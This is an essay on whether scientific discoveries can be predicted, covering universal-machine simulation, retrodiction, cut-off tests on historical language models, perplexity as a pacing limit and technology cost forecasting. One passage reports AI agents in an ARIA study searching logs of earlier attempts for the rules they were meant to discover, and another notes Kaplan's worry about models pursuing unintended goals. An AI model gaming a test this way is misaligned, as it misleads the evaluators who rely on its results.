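Universal machines in textbooks do work like this. Krumm and Müller go through one that Fred Hennie designed. Its tape holds a list of T's instructions, a copy of T's tape, and a small area that records T's current state and the symbol T is reading. The machine looks up the instruction for that state and symbol, updates its copy of the tape, records the new state, and starts again. At the end of each cycle, anyone who knows the format can read T's complete state from U's tape. If the computer that predicted John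 worked this way, it did go through his thoughts, as he worried. But the conjecture covers every possible universal machine, including ones nobody has thought of.

### A clock that simulates everything

The conjecture can't be true of every T. For example, a machine could read an input of length m, compute the 2ᵐ-th prime number, and then stop without printing anything. A universal machine could recognise this program and stop at once, since the output is always blank. Adding useless parts to the program produces infinitely many variants. So the conjecture has to exclude processes that waste most of their computation, and nobody has yet defined exactly which those are.

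Defining what it means for one machine to *contain* the steps of another is even harder. We need a way to read T's states from U's states. If the states have to match exactly, even Hennie's machine fails, because it stores T's states in its own format. But if any computable way of reading them is acceptable, almost any machine contains the steps of every other. Krumm and Müller show this with a clock, a machine that ignores its input and adds one mark to its tape at every step. To find T's state after 500 steps, we can wait until the clock has made 500 marks and then run T for 500 steps. Formally, this counts as reading T's state from the clock. In the same way, a kitchen clock would count as simulating John if we could consult an expert who sees that it is seven and works out what John is doing at that time.

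Requiring the reading to be quick does not rule out the clock. After 500 steps the clock has 500 marks on its tape, so running T for 500 steps takes no longer, in proportion, than counting the marks. *Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) shows that a trivial Turing machine can count as simulating a universal one if the decoding is unrestricted, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) shows the same for a trivial cellular automaton.

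Krumm and Müller also describe a machine that simulates T step by step but encrypts every cell of T's working memory except the one it is using. The key is extremely slow to compute, though the machine needs only a digit or two of it at a time. By any reasonable standard the machine runs T. But nobody could read T's whole state from it without breaking the entire code, so under a rule that allows only quick readings, it wouldn't count as containing T. A limit on reading time therefore accepts the clock and may well exclude a genuine simulation, though the argument for the exclusion is informal and relies on three assumptions.

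Finally, Krumm and Müller propose that the reading must preserve structure. If two states of T differ in only one symbol, U should have two similar states that represent them. Hennie's machine meets this requirement, because changing a symbol of T changes only a few marks on its tape. The clock fails it under one natural measure of similarity, for which they prove that a one-symbol change in T's state can require a change to the clock that grows faster than any computable function. But they don't settle what "similar" should mean in general, and they leave the conjecture unproved.

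Later work has not proved that an outside predictor must run the process either. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, defines an agent as having computational sourcehood if any accurate predictor must preserve the essential features of its internal organisation, but doesn't show that anything has this property. Azadi's definition of irreducibility is also flawed, because it requires the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about equal to the number of steps the process takes. The process is itself such a program, and its length stays the same however many steps it runs. For example, the one-line program that Wolfram gives for Rule 30's centre column in *A New Kind of Science* can print a hundred cells or a billion. So no process that can run for arbitrarily long meets the definition.

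In *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech (2026) rejects the philosophical use Krumm and Müller make of their account of simulation. Clech argues that an agent isn't the source of an act that earlier causes completely fixed, even if nobody could predict the act without simulating the agent.

### Faster replicas and stored answers

Suppose that creative thought is irreducible. A predictor could still finish before the thinker it predicts, because irreducibility limits how many steps it can skip but not how fast it can take them. Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem from 1986 to 1994. A replica started in 1986 and running eight times as fast would have finished the proof in 1987. It would have predicted Wiles's proof by finding it first, and Wiles would have been the second to find it. A faster replica would find the proof sooner, but it still could not predict the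 proof before discovering it.

In 1991 Wiles took up a method that Matthias Flach had recently developed. A simulation of Wiles alone would never have received Flach's work. The simulation would also have to include Flach and the people he learned from, so it would create their new ideas as well.

A stored answer can save a predictor from running the process, but only if somebody has already run it or done equivalent work. Wolfram Research's *A Billion Bits of the Center Column of the Rule 30* (2019) is a table of such answers that anyone can download. Looking up the colour of the 700-millionth cell is far quicker than running the rule, but the table doesn't include the cell after its last entry. Similarly, a visitor from 1901 could use a library that contains general relativity to find out what Einstein will write, because somebody has already done the physics. To compile a table of discoveries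 that nobody has made yet, somebody would have to make them.

### Predicting the outline

Another way to save work is to predict in less detail. Zwirn reports that Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found predictable properties in some automata that seem to be irreducible. They used *coarse-graining*, which means grouping cells into blocks and tracking the blocks but not the details inside them. If the blocks follow a simpler rule, that rule can have a shortcut even when the original rule doesn't.

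Rule 30 seems to resist coarse-graining, but we can still predict some things about it. In all the rows people have examined, row n contains close to n black cells, so row 1,000,000 almost certainly has about a million. We can't tell from this which cells are black. Predicting the count resembles an occurrence prediction about science, such as a forecast of how many papers chemists will publish next year.

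Coarse-graining may be able to predict content as well as totals. A theorem is itself a coarse feature of the brain that produces it, since it doesn't depend on where each atom was, and a simulation of Wiles could surely leave out most of his chemistry. The difficult question for (C) is how much more it could leave out. If the simulation has to keep his ideas, it must still try them and reject the bad ones, so it is a replica in the sense that matters. If it could leave out many of the ideas as well, that would be a serious problem for (C). Wiles spent long periods on approaches that failed, and it isn't obvious that a predictor would have to repeat all of them.

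Irreducibility has no particular connection with creativity. Rule 30, which generates a pattern of black and white squares, may be as irreducible as anything can be, but its billionth row doesn't solve a problem or explain anything. So even a proof that brains are irreducible wouldn't tell us what makes them creative.

### Another route to the same result

Suppose a team announces that next year it will compute a distant binary digit of π by working out all the digits up to that point. You can forecast its answer by using Plouffe's method, which skips the earlier digits. If you both calculate correctly, you will know the team's result in advance without having simulated the team, its computers or even its algorithm.

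This fits the weak conclusion, because you had to find the digit yourself. But it is a counterexample to the strong conclusion, at least as a claim about all new knowledge. Your forecast works because you and the team are answering the same question, which has only one correct answer. You need to know that they are competent and will finish, but not how they think.

The same reasoning applies to discoveries larger than a digit of π. People have often reached the same idea independently, and the search machine in 1901 finds the field equations without any information about Einstein, by a different route from his. The more tightly a problem constrains its solution, the less a predictor needs to know about the person who will solve it. Bergson's example, *Hamlet*, is at the other extreme. The problem of writing a great tragedy doesn't determine the play's text, so it's hard to see how anyone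 could have predicted it except through Shakespeare. Many theories are in between, since their equations may follow from the problem while their notation, examples and mistakes depend on the author.

Even a proof of the conjecture about universal machines would not rule out these other routes. A universal machine must reproduce what T does for *every* input, and the conjecture concerns how it manages this for most of them. To predict John's breakfast in every situation, including after a quarrel, in a heatwave, or with no eggs in the house, a machine may well have to contain something like John. But a forecaster of discoveries wants one output from one situation, and may be able to get it from the problem alone. So (C) is least convincing for a predictor that needs only a single correct result, and most convincing for one that must foresee whatever a person would do, including which wrong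 ideas he will try and when he will give up.

### If the replica is a person

Some predictions may be possible only with a replica of the person. Krumm and Müller suggest identifying John with the functional structures in his brain, whatever matter they are made of. On this view, the safe contained another representation of John, and he chose the omelette there too. If that makes the replica a person, the forecasters have not shown that a machine can do without the discoverer, because they created a second discoverer and read his work.

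People disagree about whether a simulation of a person is a person, but the argument about knowledge doesn't depend on the answer. A printed proof is knowledge in Popper's sense even if nobody was conscious while the computer produced it. The answer does matter a great deal for whether anyone should make such forecasts. If Deutsch is right that simulated people are real and can suffer, simulating Wiles a thousand times to find his chance of success means putting a thousand people through those months. In the example, 360 of them would fail to repair the proof, and the forecasters would have to decide whether to switch them off.

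## Why a discovery can be explained afterwards but not foretold

A historian can explain Wiles's proof in a few pages without simulating Wiles. She can describe the earlier results he combined, the approach that failed, and what he noticed on the morning he closed the gap. This is *retrodiction*, deriving or explaining a past event from earlier conditions when the outcome is already known. But if everything she cites existed before the proof, why couldn't somebody have used it to predict the proof?

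### A theory and a flask of bacteria

In 1887, Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. They found no sign of this motion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept believing in the ether and supposed that something hid its effects. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, by just enough to cancel the expected signal. In 1905, Einstein published special relativity, which does not need an ether.

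A historian explaining why physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory needs to know the problem, the rival theory and the new idea. She can then say that Einstein derived the shrinkage of moving objects from two general principles, whereas Lorentz had to assume it. A physicist in 1904 could have stated the problem and Lorentz's answer to it, but stating the new idea would have made her the discoverer of special relativity. Explaining the discovery is still difficult, and historians argue about how much the experiment of 1887 mattered to Einstein, but they can have that argument only because they know what he came up with.

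Evolution works in a similar way. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing *E. coli* bacteria in twelve flasks, with a little glucose as food. The liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it. Geneticists later traced the change to *citT*, a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. *E. coli* normally uses this gene only where there is no oxygen, but a copying error had put a second copy next to a genetic switch that works in air.

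The explanation again names a problem (the glucose ran out every day and the citrate was left over), some rivals (the bacteria that lived on glucose alone) and a solution. In 1988 a biologist could have described the problem and the rivals, and added that any citrate-eater would do well, but she didn't have the solution. Ten years later, three biologists reported that *E. coli* could grow on citrate in air if they gave it extra DNA that kept *citT* working. Anyone who read their paper could have said roughly what might evolve in the flasks, several years before Lenski's group noticed it in 2003. Deutsch counts genes as knowledge, so argument (A) would lead us to expect that people could foretell the adaptation once they had the design themselves.

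They still couldn't have said whether or when the ability would appear. Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from different points. The ability evolved again in only a small fraction of the new cultures, and only in those started from samples taken at generation 20,000 or later.

### Lost plays and future plays

In section 18 of *The Open Universe*, Popper argued that nothing we do can change the past, but we spend our lives trying to influence the future. He objected that determinism makes the future as fixed as the past and so ignores this difference.

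That is a difference in what we can influence, whereas what we can *know* depends more on records. We can look up Einstein's 1905 paper in a library, which we can't do with a paper from 2105. Where no record survives, the past can be as hard to recover as the future is to predict. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, of which seven survive complete. If the laws of nature are deterministic in both directions of time, the present state of the world determines every line of the lost plays. But anyone who worked out the text of a lost play would then have the play. So (A) also applies to the past whenever an idea no longer exists anywhere.

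Popper once looked for a difference between past and future in physics itself. Giovanelli's *The Past of an Electron* describes a thought experiment that Popper worked on between 1934 and 1936. Physicists generally agreed that two suitable measurements let one reconstruct an electron's path between them as precisely as one liked, although quantum mechanics forbids equally precise predictions of its future path. Werner Heisenberg had called it a matter of taste whether such a reconstruction describes anything real. Popper tried to use one to make a forbidden prediction about a second particle, and later called the attempt a "gross mistake". Einstein, Richard Tolman and Boris Podolsky had already argued in 1931 that quantum mechanics makes past events uncertain in much the same way as future ones. The uncertainty of particles is therefore a poor explanation of why we can account for old theories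 but can't predict new ones.

### Hempel's symmetry

There is an older view on which explaining and predicting are the same activity. In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction of this form:

L₁, L₂, … (general laws)
C₁, C₂, … (particular conditions)
Therefore E (the event)

An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the sun, moon and Earth. Her deduction explains the eclipse if it has already happened and predicts it if it hasn't. Hempel concluded that explanation and prediction differ only in whether the deduction is made before or after the event. Popper had said much the same, and he repeated it in *The Poverty of Historicism*, the book in whose preface he denies that we can predict the growth of knowledge.

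Scriven objected with the example of paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia that only people with untreated syphilis get. If a patient has paresis, his syphilis explains it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted it for him. Hempel replied that syphilis is only part of the explanation. A complete one would include the reason this patient fell ill and others didn't, and anybody who had known that in advance could have predicted the illness. Hempel was less sure of the converse, that every prediction is an explanation. One counterexample is that we can predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm.

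Hempel also noticed that sometimes our only evidence for one of the conditions is the event itself. An engineer may explain a bridge's collapse by a hidden crack she would never have suspected if the bridge were still standing. Hempel thought the symmetry held even here, because someone who had known about the crack could have predicted the collapse.

Explanations of discoveries are often like this. Suppose one of the conditions in the historian's account is "in 1905 it occurred to Einstein that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another". Hempel is right that anybody who had known this in 1904 could have predicted a good deal of special relativity, but nobody could have known it then without already having the theory's central idea. A crack is different, since an inspector can find one without causing the bridge to collapse. The deduction has the same form before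 and after the discovery, but because of (A), one of its premises is available only afterwards.

A determinist could start from the positions of Einstein's atoms and leave his ideas out of the premises. Deutsch would deny that the result is an explanation. In his exchange with Horgan, he says that people create things which the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe do not explain. "Explanation is not the same as prediction", he adds, "even prediction in principle". His book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) gives the example of a copper atom at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in London. A calculation from the early universe might predict that the atom would be there, but it wouldn't explain why. To explain that, we need to mention Churchill, the war, and the custom of putting up bronze statues of leaders.

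One can reply that the calculation does explain the atom's position, but at unhelpful length. This is partly a dispute about the word "explain". The dispute doesn't affect (A), because the calculation's output would contain the theory, as it did with Laplace's calculator.

### Three years of Sundays

Following somebody else's solution usually takes much less work than finding it. In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas showed that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, using a method that did not reveal its factors. Mathematicians then knew that there were factors to find, but not what they were. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole went to the blackboard at a meeting in New York and showed that

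193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927,

which is 2⁶⁷ − 1. He reportedly said later that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". The audience could check them in a few minutes.

Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. If a formal language has 30 symbols, there are 30¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, strings of 100 symbols. A computer can almost instantly check whether any one of these is a valid proof, but it could never check them all. Mathematicians search far more cleverly, and much of their skill comes from their ideas about where to look. Someone who only checks the finished proof doesn't need those ideas.

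In other subjects the gap can be smaller. Astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to test whether starlight bends as general relativity predicts, and testing a drug can take longer than designing it.

Because a solution is easy to follow, we tend to overestimate how easily people could have foreseen it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some groups how it had ended, with a different ending for each group. He then asked everybody how likely each outcome had been, judging only by the earlier events. People tended to give a higher probability to the ending they had been told. Bergson had described a similar error in his essay on the possible, calling it "the mirage of the present in the past".

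In a 1900 lecture, Lord Kelvin described two "clouds" over physics. One was the failure to detect motion through the ether, and the other was a problem about how heat energy is shared out in matter. Kelvin had picked out two important problems, but he expected to solve both within the physics he knew. The first is now part of the story of relativity and the second part of the story of quantum theory. His lecture looks like a prophecy today because we read it knowing the solutions.

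### General relativity from the library of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an experiment that removes hindsight. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggests training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it can derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. The experiment is a *cut-off test*, in which a system gets only what people knew before a certain date and has to produce what they found later.

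The choice of date makes a big difference. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity bends light, although his figure for light passing the sun was half the one he later derived. Mathematicians had already published the geometry of curved spaces, and Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. So the system would start with the problem and most of the mathematics, much closer to the theory than the physicist of 1901.

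Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, doubts that language models could take the remaining step. A *language model* is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Zahavy grants that such models are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly getting better at formal proof, but argues that they lack a mechanism for inventing explanations. Zahavy also argues that data compression, which some people think explains creativity, can't account for general relativity, because Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory.

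The answer is evidence against the compression theory, but it doesn't show what a trained model can or can't do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's models have since solved open problems that mathematicians had long thought about. Zahavy could classify these solutions as proof, though only checking a proof is pure deduction, and finding one involves guessing what to try.

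### Models that stop at 1900, 1913 and 1930

Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old text. The table compares three of these models with a modern one. The last column shows each model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing gets about 25 per cent.

| Model | Dates of the text | Amount of text | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
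| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 3.3 billion parameters | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion parameters | 43.3% |
| talkie-1930 | up to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 36 trillion tokens | 4 billion parameters | 77.4% |

The scores come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM. Michael Hla trained the model in the first row for a project called Machina Mirabilis. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes the project as an attempt to see whether the model could work out quantum mechanics. Other models include the Ranke-4B family, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946, and those in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on Polish text from before 1918.

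TypewriterLM has nearly the right cutoff date for Hassabis's test, but it gets more than half of the easy school questions wrong. Its training text is also unsuitable. Almost 98 per cent comes from books in Harvard's collection, and only 0.13 per cent from the Royal Society's scientific papers. The text is in English, while Einstein published mostly in German.

Luo and colleagues measured how surprising the model found 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model gives probability p to a description that is B bytes long, its surprise per byte is

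−log₂(p) / B.

The historical models' measured surprise was higher for events after their cut-offs, while a modern model's stayed comparatively flat. This is good evidence that the cut-offs mostly work, but weaker evidence that the later events were hard to foresee. A description of a later event may contain words that were rare in the model's training data, which would raise its surprise even if the event itself were easy to foresee.

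In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found a similar rise for their 1930 model, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. They suggest asking such models for inventions made after the cut-off, such as Sikorsky's helicopter and Turing's machine of 1936. The closest result they report is much more modest and comes from showing their models some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asking for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was shown a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

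### How later knowledge gets in

A cut-off test is worthless if the answer is in the training text. An early version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, and the larger version has picked up details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues attribute this to imperfect filtering. A modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. The most accurate systems for turning scanned pages into text are also modern AI models, and they sometimes insert modern facts.

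A less obvious leak comes from the tokenizer, a program that splits the text into pieces before training and gives common words short codes. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that a tokenizer built from modern text gives short codes to terms that became common only later. A single code for "spacetime" would give a model a small hint about which ideas were going to matter. Luo and colleagues therefore built their tokenizer from the old text alone. Teaching a model to answer questions creates another leak, because developers often use a modern AI system to judge the answers. After such training, the early version of talkie answered in the style of internet lists.

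Telling a modern model to ignore what came later doesn't help much. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work in which models recalled economic figures from their training data even when researchers told them to respect a historical cutoff. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite famous discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, to separate reasoning from recitation. The British research agency ARIA (2026) instead simulated worlds whose laws nobody had published, and found that AI agents sometimes searched the logs of earlier attempts for the rules they were supposed to discover.

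The examiners can leak the answer as well. A question such as "What theory of gravity explains Mercury's orbit by the curvature of space and time?" contains a large part of general relativity. If they run a model a million times and pick the one answer that agrees with Einstein, they are using their own knowledge of the theory to help find it. A fair test would make the system choose its own answer, using only evidence from before 1911.

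### What success or failure would mean

If a system passed a fair test and printed the field equations, it would have created general relativity a second time, which fits (A). If it got there by a route unlike Einstein's, it would be a real example of the search machine, which discovers the theory without being a replica of him or predicting that he will find it.

If the system fails, it could be because it is too small, has read too little German, or can't invent explanations at all. We would learn about that system, but a better one might succeed the following year. The failure wouldn't support Popper's and Deutsch's arguments, because they don't imply that machines can't make discoveries. Deutsch's view of computers implies that some program can.

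So the test can't determine whether (A) is true. It tests creativity, and does so well if the examiners can keep the later knowledge out.

### Predicting the next word of a scientific paper

Language models are trained to predict text, and some of that text reports discoveries. In a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. He imagined a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list could choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the next number. Multiplying the factors of Cole's number takes minutes, but finding them took Cole three years of Sundays.

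Yudkowsky made the same point about the results sections of scientific papers. The scientists learned their results by doing experiments, while the predictor has to give those results before reading them. He was describing how hard this task is, and did not say that existing models can do it.

The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Suppose one has read everything up to 1911, then reads Einstein's paper of November 1915 as far as the sentence that introduces the field equations. If it gives the right equations a high probability, it already contains them, and (A) applies. A predictor could also be perfect in the weaker sense of giving each possible continuation exactly the probability that the evidence supports. It might then divide the probability among several theories of gravity, but it would still have to contain each of those theories. Thinking can't replace every experiment.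 If a paper reports the mass of a new particle and no theory fixes that mass, a predictor can't work it out without evidence, although AI models already forecast some experimental results quite well.

A model that predicts text well may also fail to produce a discovery when prompted for one. If someone gives a current model the text "Published in 2040: a cure for Alzheimer's disease", the most likely continuation is probably fiction or a hoax, because most text with a future date is. A model that predicted the document correctly would then write a plausible but useless cure.

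Real models are also scored on their *average* success. For a text of n tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the usual measure is the loss,

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. Lower is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale, e^loss.

In a paper of 10,000 tokens, a new idea might take up only 20. Suppose a model without the idea gives each of those 20 a probability of 1/150, and a model with the idea gives each nearly 1. Since ln 150 is about 5, missing the discovery adds 20 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.01 to the average loss per token on this paper. If only one document in a hundred contains anything so new, missing all of these discoveries adds only 0.0001 to the average across all documents. A model can therefore get an excellent score and still miss nearly every discovery in the text.

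### Kaplan's objections

Whether text prediction is a good measure of ability became a practical question in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

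One is that loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for good results. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with Anthropic's own index of general capability:

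| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Pachocki had acknowledged part of this problem. According to Mint's *Explained*, he said that letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but doesn't reduce its perplexity. This matters for discovery because few people could write down a new proof without working through it first. Perplexity, like loss, measures how well a model guesses the next token of somebody else's text, and a model that guesses badly may still find the answer if it has time to work on it.

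Kaplan also objects that companies could game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. For example, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that it would predict ordinary text badly.

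Kaplan still worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. He would track loss together with other measures, including tests of finished models and of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

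## What can be foreseen about future knowledge

In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world of 1992. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* reports that they expected people to travel mainly by railway and pneumatic tube, and that none of them foresaw quantum physics, genetic engineering or the computer. Argument (A) explains those omissions, since anybody who had described quantum physics in detail in 1892 would have founded it. But the 74 also missed universal health care, and that was simply poor forecasting, because it didn't depend on any scientific discovery and Germany had introduced compulsory health insurance nine years earlier.

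Successful forecasts are a harder test of Popper's and Deutsch's arguments. Some cover only how fast knowledge will grow, while others come close to describing the new knowledge itself.

### The price of a solar panel

In *The Future as an Object of Research* (1967), Rescher dismissed forecasting science by extending past trends, because a scientific innovation is almost by definition a break with the past. He put more trust in panels of experts. However, extending past trends works surprisingly well for forecasting the cost of technologies.

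There are two main rules. The general form of *Moore's law* says that the cost y of a technology falls by the same percentage every year, while *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, says that it falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production x doubles:

Moore: y = B·e^(−mt)
Wright: y = B·x^(−w)

For example, if w = 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. If production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), Wright's law becomes y = B·e^(−wgt). The two rules then give the same forecast, with m = wg.

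Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, including beer and transistors. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, then forecast the costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly better, and that the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

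A forecast is more useful if we know how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the typical yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. From this they worked out how large the errors should be at each distance into the future. They then made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data. The actual errors closely matched the expected ones, provided that shocks in neighbouring years tended to resemble each other. They had to estimate the strength of that resemblance from the same forecasts, so the test wasn't completely independent.

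They also made a real forecast. In 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents per watt, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Their central forecast for 2023 therefore works out at

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) ≈ 0.30,

or 30 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, give 26 cents as the typical cost in 2023, and adjusting for inflation makes it about 23 cents in 2013 money. That is a good result for a ten-year forecast whose only information about solar power was its past price.

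More elaborate models did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of the cost of solar power systems between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall in cost was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year, or about 80 per cent over ten years, compared with 23 per cent in the average projection. The modellers did not intend every projection as a forecast, but governments used them to plan. The projections were so far off partly because many of the models assumed a minimum cost for solar power, and the actual cost soon fell below it.

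Way and colleagues conclude that the costs of such technologies are predictable even if the specific innovations behind them are not. Such a cost forecast is an occurrence prediction about many small discoveries at once. A forecaster in 1990 could expect cheaper solar cells without knowing that manufacturers would later slice silicon with diamond-coated wire. Like the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, the cost depends on the sum of many events and very little on any one of them.

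These results are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's claim that new knowledge rules out probabilities. New knowledge makes solar panels cheaper, yet Farmer and Lafond's probabilities were about right. Deutsch could correctly answer that a trend isn't an explanation and may stop at any time, but several of the 53 technologies did change course abruptly, and the measured forecast errors include the effect of those changes.

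The stronger reply is that the method needs a trend to extend. Way and colleagues point out that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant, and that nuclear power became more expensive. Nobody could have used the method to pick out solar cells before their cost began to fall. Trends also run into limits, as when the parts of a computer chip approach the size of a few atoms. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, if solar and wind power kept spreading at the present rate, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow down before then. Once it does, Moore's and Wright's laws will give different forecasts. Moore's law puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and Wright's law at $12 to $15 in plausible scenarios, and nobody knows which law will turn out to be more accurate.

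Predicting which technologies will matter is harder. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* rates the picks of breakthrough technologies in MIT's *Technology Review* as poor forecasts, and suggests watching how fast technologies are improving instead. The magazine was choosing among ideas that researchers already had, so argument (A) can't explain its errors.

### Hilbert's three problems

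A single breakthrough doesn't average out like this. Around 1920 the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. But nobody there, he said, would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning it doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The proofs came in the opposite order. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in 2026.

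The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, from which mathematicians can work out how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members of the Lean community certified it the next day.

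Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Mathematicians had thought a solution was decades away, according to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“*. Six weeks before the proof was announced, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* that he never thought he would see even the weaker statement proved in his lifetime. Forecasters still put the date at 2035 a week before the proof of the full hypothesis was announced, according to Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

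How bad a forecast was 2035? Suppose it meant an even chance of a proof within about nine years, or 468 weeks, with the same chance p every week. Then

(1 − p)⁴⁶⁸ = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.0015,

which is about 1 in 675. The forecasters would have given the week of 20 November very little chance, but they would have said the same about any other week. They would also have given a proof within the first year a chance of about 7 per cent. Things with a 7 per cent chance happen fairly often, so one early proof doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable.

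Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. We can't calculate a success rate from this without knowing how many problems the company's system tried and failed to solve. But so many solutions at once must have a common cause, AI systems that can do research mathematics, rather than luck on separate problems. A number theorist who used progress in number theory to estimate how close the Riemann hypothesis was to being settled would have missed that cause.

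Predictions of whether or when a discovery will happen can also fail because the content of new knowledge is unpredictable. The date of the proof depended on discoveries in another field, and a forecaster couldn't have said in 1990, or even in 2015, what those would be. Forecasts from cost curves are less affected because one surprise seldom changes the average much.

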